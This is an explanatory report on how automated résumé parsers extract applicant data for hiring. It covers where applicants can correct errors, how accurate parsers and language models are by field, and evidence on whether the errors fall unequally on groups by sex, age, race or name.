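# Automated résumé parsing in hiring: errors, applicant correction and fairness

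## How a résumé becomes a database record, and where applicants can correct it

In résumé parsing, software called a résumé parser extracts facts from a résumé, which each applicant lays out as they please, and puts each fact into a fixed database field, such as job title, start date or degree. The fields for one applicant make up the parsed record. The parser runs inside or alongside an applicant tracking system (ATS), the software an employer uses to receive, store, search and process job applications.

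A parsing error is a field that is missing, wrong, invented or attached to the wrong job or school. Many systems include a correction step, which shows applicants some of the parsed fields and lets them make changes before submitting. Any error left in the record afterwards is called residual error. Recruiters can search and sort records without opening the résumés behind them, so an error may lead a recruiter to overlook an applicant without seeing the original résumé.

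### From file to fields

A hypothetical payroll supervisor has held two jobs for five years each. The supervisor's résumé is a two-column PDF, with the jobs in the wide column and skills and a certificate in a sidebar. *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the full route such a file takes through a system that the Chinese company Alibaba uses in its own hiring.

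A parser first extracts the text from the résumé. Most PDFs store characters and their positions on the page, which software can copy directly. Words inside an image must be converted to text by optical character recognition (OCR). Zhu and colleagues copy the stored text, mask the areas it covers, and run OCR on the images that remain. But Lever, which sells an applicant tracking system (ATS), says in *Understanding Resume Parsing* that its parser cannot handle image files. It suggests trying to highlight the text with the cursor. If that fails, the parser probably cannot extract it.

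The extracted text consists of fragments with coordinates. Sorting them from top to bottom and left to right works for a plain page, but on the supervisor's page it interleaves the columns and puts "Excel" from the sidebar in the middle of a job title. About 20% of the résumés that Zhu and colleagues examined had layouts that break this simple order. They trained an image model on some 500 résumés to find the main blocks of a page. The software then orders the blocks and the lines within each block, and numbers every line.

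Next the parser divides the résumé into sections. Textkernel, whose parser other firms build into their recruitment software, explains in *Parser Output* that its product does this early on and sends each section to a sub-parser for that kind of content. Where a heading is missing, the software estimates where the section begins. A job filed under the wrong heading goes to the wrong sub-parser, so a mistake at this stage leads to others. If a document looks like an academic CV, with long lists of publications and talks, the parser processes only the first work-history section. Textkernel says this usually makes the result far more accurate, though it leaves out any jobs in a second work-history section.

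The next step is field extraction. The Alibaba system sends the numbered text to a language model three times in parallel, once each for contact details, work experience and education. For long job descriptions, the model returns only a range of line numbers, such as 15 to 25, and ordinary software copies those lines, so the model cannot paraphrase them. A final check discards any job whose employer and title do not occur in the original document. This catches invented jobs but would not catch a real title attached to the wrong real employer, since both are in the document.

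The last step before storage is normalisation, which turns varied wording into standard values. Much of it is guesswork about context:

- **Dates.** "5/1/09" is a day in May or in January depending on the country, which Textkernel's parser infers from language, phone numbers and addresses. Where a résumé gives only a year, the newer version of the product, documented in *Parse a Resume*, enters 01 for the month and day and flags them as not found. "Present" also needs a reference date. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Textkernel warns customers that if they do not supply the date on which the document was last changed, the parser will treat the latest job on an old résumé as current.
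- **Job titles and skills.** The parser matches the applicant's words to entries in a taxonomy, a standard list with synonyms. Textkernel's list has more than 13,000 skills and 250,000 synonyms for them. When a customer turns on title normalisation, it covers only the three most recent jobs.
- **Degrees.** Every degree becomes one of a fixed set of types, ranked roughly by level. Textkernel concedes that the ranking is ambiguous, for instance on whether a professional degree sits above or below a master's.

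The stored record also contains figures that the software calculates from other fields. Textkernel computes months of work experience from the start and end dates of jobs, counting overlapping periods once and ignoring statements such as "I have 15 years of experience". The payroll supervisor's total should be 120 months. If the parser loses the dates of the first job, the total falls to 60, even if a sentence at the top of the résumé mentions ten years in payroll.

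### Rules, statistics and language models

The earliest parsers used handwritten rules. For example, a rule might label a string with an @ sign as an email address, or a line under "Education" that contains "University" as a school. Rules run fast but fail on wording and layouts that their writers did not foresee. Statistical parsers instead learn patterns from labelled résumés. Zhu and colleagues trace their development from a two-pass system by Yu and colleagues to a 2016 system by Chen and colleagues. In the two-pass system, one model divided the résumé into sections and others labelled the details inside them. The 2016 system added font size and page position as clues. Later versions replaced the hand-picked clues with neural networks.

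A large language model needs only the résumé's text and an instruction listing the fields to extract. It handles unfamiliar phrasing better, but it can also produce text that isn't in the résumé. Textkernel says it has rarely seen this in its own evaluations. The company sells a language-model parser that is slower and more expensive than its standard one. Customers can switch between the two with a single setting, and both return data in the same format, so a record's format doesn't show which kind of parser produced it.

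### Recording facts and judging applicants

Parsing records information from a résumé, such as the month someone became a payroll supervisor. Screening is the separate task of judging whether that experience is good enough for the role. A screening tool is software that filters, scores or ranks applicants, using either the parsed record or the résumé text. The job board Indeed conflates the two tasks in *An Employer's Guide to Resume Parsing*, which credits parsing with filtering out candidates who do not meet a role's requirements.

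If a record shows 60 months of experience when the applicant has 120, correcting a date fixes the error. But an employer's search can also exclude people whose records contain no errors. In an example from Indeed's guide, an employer searches for "time management", and the software drops everyone who did not list the phrase, including people whose work plainly required it. A correction step that only restores what the résumé says would not help them.

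The simplest way employers use the record is to search it. Norfolk State University's *Job Application Recruiting Process Overview*, a guide for staff who hire through Workday's ATS, explains that they can filter candidates by skills and years of experience. Textkernel distinguishes search, in which a person writes the query, from automated matching, in which the software picks the criteria from the job advertisement and ranks the applicants. According to the company's developer documentation, its current matching engine scores skills only on the normalised entries and ignores the applicant's own words. A skill that isn't matched to the taxonomy therefore adds nothing to that part of the score.

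A knockout filter fails anyone who misses a fixed requirement. Oracle's PeopleSoft software has an online screening step that works this way, and *Applying for Jobs*, from its documentation, describes a confirmation page that can show applicants a pass or fail message. Knockout filters often use applicants' direct answers to questions, which parsing errors don't affect. But a parsing error can change the result when the filter uses computed experience. If the minimum is eight years, the payroll supervisor passes with 120 months of computed experience and fails with 60.

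Employers using Workday can rate candidates on fields they choose, each with its own scoring table and weight (*Create Candidate Rating Template*). Workday also sells HiredScore, which grades each applicant from A to D on how well the résumé fits the job description. Recruiters can sort and filter by grade, but in *Concept: HiredScore Grades* the company tells them that a C or D candidate may still be a great fit. A low grade therefore moves an applicant down the list, and a person decides whether to reject them. Product documentation can't establish how far down the list recruiters read.

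According to Workday's *FAQ* for HiredScore, the product assigns no grade when it cannot parse a résumé. A recruiter who filters for A and B grades will not see that applicant, however qualified. In August 2026 Workday released an optional version, described in *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026), in which a language model checks each qualification separately against the parsed résumé. This version still relies on the older parsing step for the résumé data that the model checks.

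Some tools use the résumé itself, so an error in a field, or its correction, may not affect their results. Workday's *Concept: Candidate Profiles* describes a keyword search over the candidate's original résumé, and SAP, another large vendor, includes both résumé data and profile fields in its candidate search. Workday also describes the attached résumé as the basis for HiredScore's grades, so an applicant who corrects a date in the application form may leave the graded copy unchanged.

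### Where an applicant can step in

Applicants can first correct the record on the application form. The parser fills in the form from their uploaded résumé, and they can edit it before submitting. The University of Mississippi Medical Center tells applicants that uploading a résumé is optional and asks those who do to check that the information transferred correctly. Some forms also flag entries that need correcting. The undated guide *Job Aid for applying using the Resume Parser* shows a warning that appears when a degree doesn't match any on the employer's list; the applicant must then choose a degree and major from drop-down menus.

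How much of the parsed data applicants can see on the form depends on the vendor and the employer. Workday explains in *Concept: Resume Parsing* that its parser does not fill in languages, skills or any field the employer has hidden. Employers can also hide résumé parsing from outside applicants while keeping it for recruiters, which Workday presents as a way to speed up applications for jobs that need no résumé. If a recruiter parses a résumé under that setting, the applicant has no parsed fields to check.

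The second place applicants may be able to correct their data is a saved candidate profile. SAP's *Creating Candidate Profile* describes an online record that prefills later applications and that recruiters can search even if the person has not applied for anything. Employers decide which fields candidates can see or edit. The profile and the application are separate copies, so changes to the profile do not alter applications already submitted. SAP's candidate search covers profiles and résumés but not application data, so a correction made only in an application does not show up in a recruiter's search.

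Uploading a better résumé does not always update the candidate's profile. According to SAP's *Updating Resume on Candidate Profile*, candidates normally see a dialogue box where they choose whether to keep the existing profile or overwrite it. On one version of the careers site for existing employees, there is no dialogue box and the parser fills only empty fields, so an old error remains after each new upload until someone edits the field by hand.

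Once an applicant submits an application, the employer largely controls edits to it. *Update Candidate Application*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison guide for recruiters using Workday, describes how recruiters can change the experience section for candidates, who can only view or withdraw the application after submitting it. To get an error corrected, the applicant has to notice it and ask the recruiter. Recruiters may also have better tools for spotting errors. When a recruiter parses a résumé again in Bullhorn's applicant tracking system, a preview shows each field's current and new values side by side, and the recruiter can reject individual changes.

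The last chance is a dispute after rejection, which depends mostly on the law and on the applicant learning that a record was wrong.

At each of these points, applicants can't see some of what the software holds. Textkernel's output can include a gender inferred from a first name, a management score based only on the wording of job titles, a prediction of whether the person wants permanent work, and an alert about anything "abnormal" in the career, such as a former manager who no longer manages. It also labels the parser's confidence in each employer and title, and Textkernel recommends reviewing those marked "Probable". The business that bought the parser receives all this and decides what to display. A separate report lists problems with the résumé itself, such as jobs without dates. Textkernel advises against passing those findings to candidates without a sophisticated process for helping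 them improve, because it says doing so would frustrate them.

Workday presents its calculated employment gaps and its explanations of which requirements an applicant met as features for recruiters, and SAP presents its skills compatibility score the same way. The documentation from these three vendors does not describe any screen where applicants can see the extracted text, which would be the quickest way for them to discover that the parser had merged two columns.

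### Measuring errors and unequal outcomes

Researchers often evaluate these systems in one of two ways. They compare the parser's output with a correct record that people have checked, or they count who gets through a stage of hiring.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the fields a parser produced that are correct | 90 fields produced, 81 correct: 90% |
| Recall | Share of the fields in the résumé that the parser got right | 100 fields in the résumé, 81 correct: 81% |
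| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 90% and 81% give 0.85 |
| Wrongful rejection | Rejection of an applicant who meets the employer's own criteria; a false negative | 200 applicants qualify, 30 of them rejected: a rate of 15% |
| Selection rate | Share of a group's applicants who pass a stage | 40 of 100 pass: 40% |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate | 40% against 50%: 0.80 |
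| Four-fifths rule | US rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign | 36% against 50% is 0.72: below the line |

Precision and recall depend on what counts as correct. Zhu and colleagues accept a partial match for employers, schools and job titles, compare dates by year and month, and require a near-exact match for names and email addresses. A stricter rule would lower the same parser's score. An average score also doesn't show which fields failed, which matters because a missing start date can do far more damage than a misspelt street name.

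US federal agencies set out the four-fifths rule in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The rule is a screening device, and failing it does not prove discrimination. In small groups, a few people can change the result. If 5 of 10 applicants pass in one group and 3 of 10 in another, the ratio of their pass rates is 0.60, but one more pass in the second group raises it to 0.80, the rule's threshold.

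An impact ratio can also be 1.0 when an employer wrongly rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than from another. Suppose an employer selects 40 people from each of two groups of 100, and everyone selected is qualified. If 50 people in the first group were qualified and 80 in the second, the employer has wrongly rejected 20% of the qualified applicants in the first group and 50% in the second. A researcher can't measure that difference without knowing who was qualified, which is hard to determine from records full of parsing errors.

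## How often parsers get fields wrong, and which ones

In a 2025 test on real résumés, parsers built on language models got about 95% of dates, employers and job titles right, while a commercial parser got about 90%. All of them did worse on long job descriptions. How much harm an error does depends partly on its type.

### Six kinds of error

Suppose the payroll supervisor from the earlier example was a payroll officer at a hospital from July 2014 to June 2019, then a payroll supervisor at a bus company from July 2019 to June 2024. A parser could get the record wrong in six ways.

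| Error | Example | Effect on a test score |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The certificate in the sidebar is missing | Lowers recall |
| Wrong value | The hospital job ends in June 2016 | Lowers precision and recall |
| Wrong attachment | "Payroll supervisor" appears beside the hospital | Lowers both, if the test checks each job separately |
| Merged or split entries | Two jobs become one, or one becomes two | Merging lowers recall; splitting lowers precision |
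| Invention | The skills list includes software that the résumé never mentions | Lowers precision |
| Bad normalisation | The certificate becomes a bachelor's degree | None, if the test compares the text before this step |

Omissions can be hard to notice because everything left in the record may be correct. *JobMatchAI* (2026) describes a job-matching system whose parser was tested on 45 labelled résumés. Its skill extractor had a precision of 94% and a recall of 12%, so nearly every skill it listed was correct, but it missed almost nine in ten of the skills in the résumés. A simpler extractor found 60% of the skills, but more than half of its output was wrong. When the developers tested the whole system, they found that missing skills were the limiting factor in its search results.

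Parsers can also invent details that make an applicant look better qualified. *Augmented Fine-Tuned LLMs for Enhanced Recruitment Automation* (2025) gives the example of a language model that credits someone with "Java expertise" because the résumé mentions JavaScript, a different programming language. The paper uses this as an illustration and does not count how often it happens.

Merged and split entries show up most clearly in large collections. *JobHop v2* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract career histories from about 400,000 résumés held by the Flemish public employment service. Multi-column layouts caused the model to extract some jobs twice. It split other jobs into several entries, and in cleaning the output the researchers merged about 19,432 of these, equal to roughly 1% of the two million jobs in the finished dataset. Some jobs also had end dates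 earlier than their start dates.

Cleaning can also introduce errors. Johary and colleagues deleted any job that appeared to last more than 40 years. Such a length usually indicates a bad date, but the rule would also delete a real 41-year job. To normalise the data, their software gave each job a standard occupation code only if confidence in the match was above a threshold, which left 6.9% of jobs as "unknown". A lower threshold would have left fewer jobs uncoded but produced more wrong codes.

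### Accuracy by type of field

Zhu and colleagues, who built the Alibaba parser, ran the 2025 test. They collected 13,100 real résumés from Alibaba's hiring system and made 2,994 synthetic ones by having a language model fill résumé templates with new content. They used most of these to train a small language model for the parser, leaving only 100 real résumés and 494 synthetic ones for the test.

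If a test compares extracted jobs with the true jobs in order, and the parser misses the first job on a résumé, the test compares every later job with the wrong one. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculate how similar each extracted job is to each true job, using key fields such as the employer and title. They then use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If the parser finds only the supervisor's bus company job, the algorithm pairs it with the true bus company job and leaves the hospital job unmatched.

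The test then compares individual fields within the matched entries. The paper defines accuracy as the share of these fields that are correct, so a job that the parser missed completely lowers recall but does not affect accuracy.

| Accuracy on 100 real résumés | Dates | Employers, titles, schools, degrees and similar | Long descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bello, a commercial parser | 92.1% | 88.5% | 54.0% |
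| Claude 4 on plain OCR text | 97.9% | 93.7% | 58.2% |
| Claude 4 in the Alibaba pipeline | 96.3% | 96.4% | 86.9% |
| Small fine-tuned model in the pipeline | 95.6% or 98.1% | 95.3% or 95.6% | 86.6% or 88.0% |

The last row has two figures in each cell because two tables in the paper disagree.

Long descriptions improved most. Claude 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, got 58.2% of them right when it received plain OCR text and had to write out each description itself. It got 86.9% right inside the pipeline, which puts the page in reading order and copies descriptions by line number. A description counts as right only if it is more than 90% similar to the original, so one marked wrong may still contain most of the right words, and a keyword search could still find it.

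The score for dates, by contrast, fell slightly, from 97.9% to 96.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that dates are short and regular enough for the model to find without help, and that dividing the page into blocks adds a few mistakes. The difference is too small to rely on in a sample of 100 résumés.

Bello's errors were mostly omissions. 96.8% of the dates it produced were right, but it recovered only 81.3% of the dates on the real résumés and 74.0% of employers, titles, schools and similar fields. An employer that filters applicants by experience calculated from these dates would be working from records in which almost a fifth of the dates were missing or wrong.

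Zhu and colleagues tested which parts of their system mattered by removing them one at a time (ablation), using only the synthetic résumés.

| Version of the system | Dates | Employers, titles, schools, degrees and similar | Long descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 89.7% | 95.2% | 85.8% |
| OCR only, without the text stored in the PDF | 89.2% | 94.5% | 74.3% |
| No reordering of the page | 89.2% | 95.0% | 75.8% |
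| Model writes out descriptions itself | 89.7% | 95.2% | 78.1% |

Each part added between 8 and 12 points of accuracy on long descriptions and less than one point on everything else. The ablation reports only accuracy, so columns may affect dates and job titles more than these figures show. If a scrambled page made the parser miss a whole job, the loss would appear in recall, which the paper does not give for these versions.

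Names and contact details fall outside all three groups of fields. In *From Chaos to Automation*, Kurowski, Lu and Reijers (2025) tested an older system that combined hand-coded patterns, name-recognition software and GPT-3.5 on 40 computer-generated résumés. The system found every email address and phone number, since both follow a fixed pattern. It also found 98% of education entries, 95% of job titles and 83% of names. Names have no fixed pattern, and software that learned from examples may recognise familiar names more easily than others, but an average across all names can't show whether it does.

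### How far to trust these figures

Zhu and colleagues built the system that won their test, and several of their choices favoured it. They fine-tuned its model on 13,000 résumés from the same Alibaba collection as the 100 real résumés in the test. To make the answer key, they ran their own pipeline with a large Alibaba model, and people then corrected the output by hand. Any mistake the correctors missed would stay in the key, so the pipeline would get credit for repeating it, and a rival that read the résumé correctly would be marked wrong.

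The synthetic test was probably easier than the full synthetic collection, because Zhu and colleagues trained on the 2,500 longest résumés and tested on only the shortest. All the synthetic résumés are in Chinese, and the real ones mix Chinese and English, so the results may not carry over to résumés in Spanish or Arabic. They also may not carry over to the parsers that Workday, SAP and Textkernel sell, which the researchers did not test.

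A more basic problem is that some of the paper's overall F1 scores are too high for the precision and recall reported with them. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it cannot be higher than their ordinary average, even when all three are averaged over the same fields. For Bello on real résumés, the paper gives a precision of 0.836 and a recall of 0.746, which average 0.791, but an F1 of 0.817. For Claude 4 on plain OCR text, the F1 of 0.919 is higher than both precision (0.896) and recall (0.901). Either the figures cover different sets of fields or some of them are wrong. The accuracy figures by field type are a safer guide, even with the conflicting values for the fine-tuned model.

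### What happens to columns

*ParseBench*, a benchmark of general business documents, shows more closely what goes wrong when software reads a page with columns. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026), who work for LlamaIndex, tested 14 systems that turn pages into text. LlamaIndex's own product came first overall. One part of the benchmark uses about 500 pages from the internet to check for missing, invented or repeated text and for text in the wrong order. The best systems scored about 90% on this part.

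One of the pages comes from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and has three columns. Four systems handled it very differently:

- LlamaParse, the LlamaIndex product, read each column from top to bottom and got the order entirely right.
- Extend, a commercial parser, read straight across the page. It put "DEPARTMENT OF ENERGY" from the first column next to "to receive specific instructions" from the second.
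- Amazon's Textract mostly kept the right order but repeated so much text that only 34% of words passed the check for duplicates.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, mixed entries from the second and third columns. It also changed a phone number from 502–6522 to 502–6532 and turned the company name "EDF Renewables" into "EDF25 Borrowing".

Extend's mistake would put "Excel" in the supervisor's job title. Repeated text could cause the same job to be listed twice, as it did for Johary and colleagues. Haiku's changes would be harder to spot, because a phone number with one wrong digit still looks like a phone number.

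The example shows what kinds of error to expect, but not how often they occur in hiring. A Federal Register page has three dense columns of similar width, while a two-column résumé often has a narrow sidebar with short lines, which may be easier or harder to separate. LlamaParse's result shows that software can handle columns, so how well an applicant's résumé is parsed depends heavily on which software the employer bought.

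### Newer tests and newer models

Claude 4 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the figures from Zhu and colleagues probably understate how well a parser built on a current model could perform. The newer tests only partly support this, because each measures something slightly different.

Johary and colleagues tested their extraction on 200 real résumés in Dutch, French and English. Their best model, GPT-OSS-120B, is an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It found 96.4% of the entries that human annotators had listed, and 93.9% of the entries it produced matched one of theirs.

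The model scored 83.9 out of 100 overall, but the scoring gives partial credit, so this is not the share of fields it got right. Even a date with the correct year and month earns only 85 points. A better comparison is the agreement between different sets of labels. The researchers had two other sets, one that an AI agent revised from the human labels and one that it wrote from scratch. The human labels agreed with these at 86.6, less than three points above the model's score.

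Johary and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining error reflects résumés that people could reasonably interpret differently. Two things weaken that conclusion. An AI agent helped produce the labels behind the 86.6 figure, and the researchers acknowledge that it may share tendencies with the models under test. The model also received the résumés as plain text, with personal details masked, so the test mostly leaves out errors that arise when software reads a PDF.

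Results were much worse in *ExtractBench*, a benchmark from the company Contextual AI (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026). It tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on seven synthetic PDF résumés, each with 31 fields to fill in. The models passed between 3.7% and 24.0% of the fields.

Most of the gap between this result and 96% comes from the scoring method. The models had to return their answers in JSON, a strict text format for data, and an answer with a formatting error such as a stray comma scored zero on all 31 fields. Only 26 of the 42 answers were valid, and even in those, only about 30% of fields passed. The seven résumés contain 1,007 separate values, but the benchmark scores just 217 fields, so one pass or fail can cover a whole list of jobs or skills. Two of the seven were also seven-page academic CVs, much longer than most résumés.

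Formatting faults have since become rare. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese recruitment benchmark, models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash returned valid JSON in 98% to 100% of answers. Valid answers can still be wrong. In one set of 872 answers that all contained a readable verdict, 70% of the verdicts matched the reference. In that task the models give a verdict and an explanation, so the 70% doesn't measure how accurately they copy fields from a résumé.

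The nearest evidence on field accuracy for 2026 models comes from documents other than résumés. A separate benchmark from LlamaIndex, also called *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), covers 370 business documents such as insurance claims and tax forms. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on documents of more than 50, while LlamaIndex's own extraction product scored 96.6% and 94.4%. On long documents, models failed mainly because they stopped before the end of a list, which is less likely on a two-page résumé. On dense forms, they filled in fields that were blank on the page or put a date or amount in the wrong field. They could make the same mistakes on a résumé with many similar-looking dates.

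None of these tests measures how accurately the strongest models of late 2026 extract résumé fields. Better models also help only where employers use them, so a Textkernel customer who keeps the standard parser gets none of the improvement.

### How one wrong date spreads

Return to the payroll supervisor, and suppose that the parser misreads the end of the hospital job as June 2016. One digit is wrong.

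| | Correct record | Record with the misread date |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital job | July 2014 to June 2019: 60 months | July 2014 to June 2016: 24 months |
| Bus company job | July 2019 to June 2024: 60 months | July 2019 to June 2024: 60 months |
| Computed experience | 120 months | 84 months |
| Computed gap | None | July 2016 to June 2019: 36 months |

If the employer requires eight years (96 months) of experience, the supervisor no longer meets the requirement. If the employer has no minimum but its software shows recruiters employment gaps, as Workday's does, they will see a false three-year gap in the middle of the supervisor's career. A test with 19 fields would still score this record at 95%.

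The same mistake in the other direction would count equally in an accuracy score but could be harmless. If the parser had put the end of the hospital job a year late, in June 2020, the two jobs would have overlapped. Software that counts overlapping months once, as Textkernel's does, would still calculate a total of 120 months and find no gap.

Automatic checks catch some bad dates. Software can flag an end date of June 2010 without looking at the résumé, because it falls before the job began. An end date of June 2016 is possible, so it would pass that check. It would also pass the check in the Alibaba system, which confirms only that the employer and job title occur in the document. To find the error, a person or program must compare the date with the original page.

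For this reason, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, recommends measuring how parsing errors change hiring decisions. It argues that a parser with a slightly lower F1 may be the better choice if its errors rarely delete a mandatory qualification. The review also proposes that software link each claim about an applicant to the place in the résumé that supports it, and mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unknown. A missing certificate would then count as unknown, whereas an ordinary filter treats the applicant as not having it. This would help with omissions, but it would not help the supervisor if the software linked the wrong date to the right line and marked it as supported.

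### How many records are entirely correct

High accuracy on each field can still leave many records with a mistake somewhere. The real résumés in the Alibaba test have 19 kinds of field, and the fine-tuned model's overall accuracy was about 96%. If every field has a 96% chance of being right, and an error in one field makes an error in another no more or less likely, the chance that all 19 are right is 0.96 multiplied by itself 19 times:

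0.96¹⁹ ≈ 0.46

So 46% of records would be fully correct. That share falls as records contain more values. An applicant with several jobs has an employer, a title and two dates for each, and with 40 values per record, only about 20% of records would be fully correct.

In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent. A page that the software reads in the wrong order can spoil many fields at once, and a job that it misses takes the employer, title and dates with it. When errors cluster like this, the same number of errors falls on fewer people. An accuracy of 96% over 19 fields means 76 wrong fields per 100 résumés, and those 76 errors can fall in very different ways:

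| How the errors fall | Fully correct records |
|---|---|
| No résumé has more than one | 24% |
| Independently | 46% |
| Accuracy is 99% on 80% of résumés and 84% on the other 20% | 67% |
| All in the same 4% of résumés, with every field wrong | 96% |

The 20% in the third row is the share of résumés that Zhu and colleagues found to have complex layouts. The accuracies of 99% and 84% are invented, to show what would happen if layout caused most of the errors. In that case, the fifth of applicants with complex layouts would have four-fifths of the wrong fields, about three per résumé. Their chance of a fully correct record would be 4%, compared with 83% for applicants with simple layouts.

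## Whether parsing errors fall more on some groups

No published study appears to have compared résumé parsers' error rates for each field by applicants' race, national origin or disability. There are two partial tests for sex and age, but one covers only the normalisation of job titles and the other has a weak answer key. The rest of the evidence is indirect, and most of it concerns software that finds people's names in ordinary text, a task similar to finding applicants' names in résumés.

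### Two partial tests

Quer, Via and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing bias and discrimination in an algorithmic hiring use case*, examined job-title normalisation at InfoJobs, a large Spanish job board. A language model assigns each job in a candidate's history to a standard title, and the software discards the result if the model's confidence is too low. The researchers checked the model's choices for about 27,000 real job entries and concluded that they saw no discrimination by gender. The counts in their own tables show a gap:

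| Group | Job entries | Wrong titles | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 12,316 | 83 | 0.7% |
| Women | 14,708 | 281 | 1.9% |
| Under 25 | 4,392 | 23 | 0.5% |
| 25 to 45 | 15,771 | 154 | 1.0% |
| Over 45 | 6,862 | 187 | 2.7% |

Quer and colleagues relied mainly on the true positive rate, which was above 99.9% for both sexes. They calculated this as the share of correct titles that passed the confidence check, so it does not measure how often the model chose a wrong title. They also identified under-25s as the group for which the model could improve, although that group had the lowest error rate.

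The gap doesn't prove that the model treats women's entries worse, because women and men hold different jobs and some titles are harder to classify. Among office administrators, the model was right for 95% of women's entries and 82% of men's, but among sales agents it did better for men. The test also scored only entries whose wording exactly matched a title in the taxonomy, which were a little over half of the data and probably easier to classify than the rest.

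*Bias Analysis in CV Parsing Pipeline*, an undated project on GitHub, comes closer to testing extraction itself. Its developers compared a proprietary parser's output for several thousand Italian CVs with an answer key. According to the project's *Pipeline* page, they produced the key with their own pattern-matching software, so some of the parser's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the key.

| Share found by the parser | Men | Women | Long CVs | Short CVs |
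|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licences | 42% | 39% | 38% | 47% |
| Languages | 67% | 64% | 63% | 69% |
| Job titles | 53% | 56% | 56% | 51% |

The parser missed a lot of information in every group. The gaps between men and women were small, sometimes favouring men and sometimes women, and the differences between northern, central and southern Italy were no larger. CV length mattered more. The project's *Results* page describes short CVs as disadvantaged on driving licences because the parser reported licences for fewer of the applicants who sent them (an impact ratio of 0.75). But the parser found a larger share of the licences mentioned in short CVs than in longer ones. The ratio is probably low because fewer applicants with short CVs listed a licence. An audit of parsing therefore needs error rates and can't rely on selection rates.

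### Older tests of name recognition

Many parsers have used named entity recognition to find the applicant's name. This software labels words in a text with categories such as person, place or organisation. Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, tested five such models on US baby names from 1880 to 2018. They put each name into nine templates, such as the name followed by "is a person", and counted an error whenever a model did not label the name as a person.

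On that template, all five models made more errors on girls' names once the researchers weighted names by how many babies received them. One of them, Flair, mistook Charlotte, Sofia and Victoria for places, and did the same with boys' names such as Jordan. Mehrabi and colleagues point to the training data as a possible cause, because women's names made up 62% of the distinct names in the census data but only 42% of those in two standard training sets.

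One of the nine templates contained only the name, which is how a name usually appears at the top of a résumé. Flair did worse on this template than on full sentences, where it could use the surrounding words as context. A parser built on a model like Flair might therefore make more name errors than one would expect from the model's scores on ordinary prose.

A year later, Mishra, He and Belli (2020), in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, compared names by ethnicity as well as sex. They chose 123 first names in eight groups and put them into sentence templates in every combination, which gave 217 million sentences. This is how often three of the systems recognised the names:

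| Names | CoreNLP | spaCy, large model | Model using ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 97.2% | 95.8% | 91.2% |
| White men | 96.9% | 92.6% | 90.7% |
| Black women | 79.4% | 89.1% | 89.4% |
| Black men | 88.6% | 78.3% | 89.9% |
| Hispanic women | 86.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| Hispanic men | 86.3% | 81.5% | 86.0% |
| Muslim women | 87.5% | 82.9% | 81.3% |
| Muslim men | 94.8% | 82.9% | 92.7% |

The gaps depend heavily on the software. CoreNLP failed to recognise about one in five Black women's names and one in 36 White women's. ELMo, which builds words from their letters and so handles unfamiliar words better, had the smallest gaps between groups. With only about 15 names per group, a few difficult names can shift a group's average. Jana and Santiago were among the three names ELMo recognised least often, and it tended to mistake both for places.

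*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) reports a more realistic test of nine tools that remove names from medical records. The researchers filled 100 templates based on real hospital notes with names from 16 sets that differed by sex, race, popularity and decade. All nine tools recognised women's names at least as well as men's, the reverse of what Mehrabi and colleagues had found. Most tools still showed race gaps, though not always in the same direction. On average, the tools recognised rare White names more often than moderately popular Asian ones.

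Two findings from that study matter for résumés. The hardest names were those with another meaning in English, such as An. Notes were hardest when they contained long lists of medication with little ordinary prose around the names, and résumés also consist largely of lists.

Xiao and colleagues then retrained spaCy on clinical notes filled with either popular or diverse names. They measured the race gap as the average distance between each group's recall and the overall recall. Training on popular names raised F1 from 0.74 to 0.85 but more than tripled the race gap, from 0.027 to 0.094. Training on diverse names raised F1 to 0.97 and left the race gap about the same as before retraining. A company can therefore improve its parser's average score while widening the gap between groups.

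### Names in language models

Newer parsers pass the whole résumé to a language model. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on more than 12,000 real names that are one letter away from the name of something else, such as the surname Adomite and the mineral adamite. GPT-5 recognised 72% of these names, and 12% of those resembling minerals, compared with 97% of common American first names.

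The researchers wrote the sentences to be ambiguous ("traces of Adomite"), and human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a sample of difficult names. A name in large type above an email address on a résumé is much easier to identify. A parser's prompt can also specify that a name belongs there, and hints helped in the study, where one worked example raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 78% to 95%. Gemini 3.0, tested after the paper was accepted, reached 92% to 93% without any hint. The problem is probably small in parsers that use current models, at least for the applicant's own name. It may last longer for the names of unfamiliar employers and schools, which appear in the middle of a page with no fixed position.

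Unequal treatment can also begin before the model processes the text, when the text is split into chunks called tokens. Emily may be one token and Emilee two. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter rolls against the vocabularies of 12 model families. Among 7,469 fairly common names, at least one vocabulary had a single token for 47% of names associated with White voters, 46% of those associated with Asian voters and 18% of those associated with Black voters. The gap between Black and White names remained after the researchers adjusted for name frequency and length.

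This is weak evidence about parsing, since a model can correctly copy a name split into three tokens, and Nayeem and Rafiei did not test copying. The pattern also differs from that in the medical tools, several of which performed poorly on Asian names even though these were single tokens about as often as White names. The comparison is loose because those tools were of an older kind, but it gives no reason to use token counts as a substitute for error rates.

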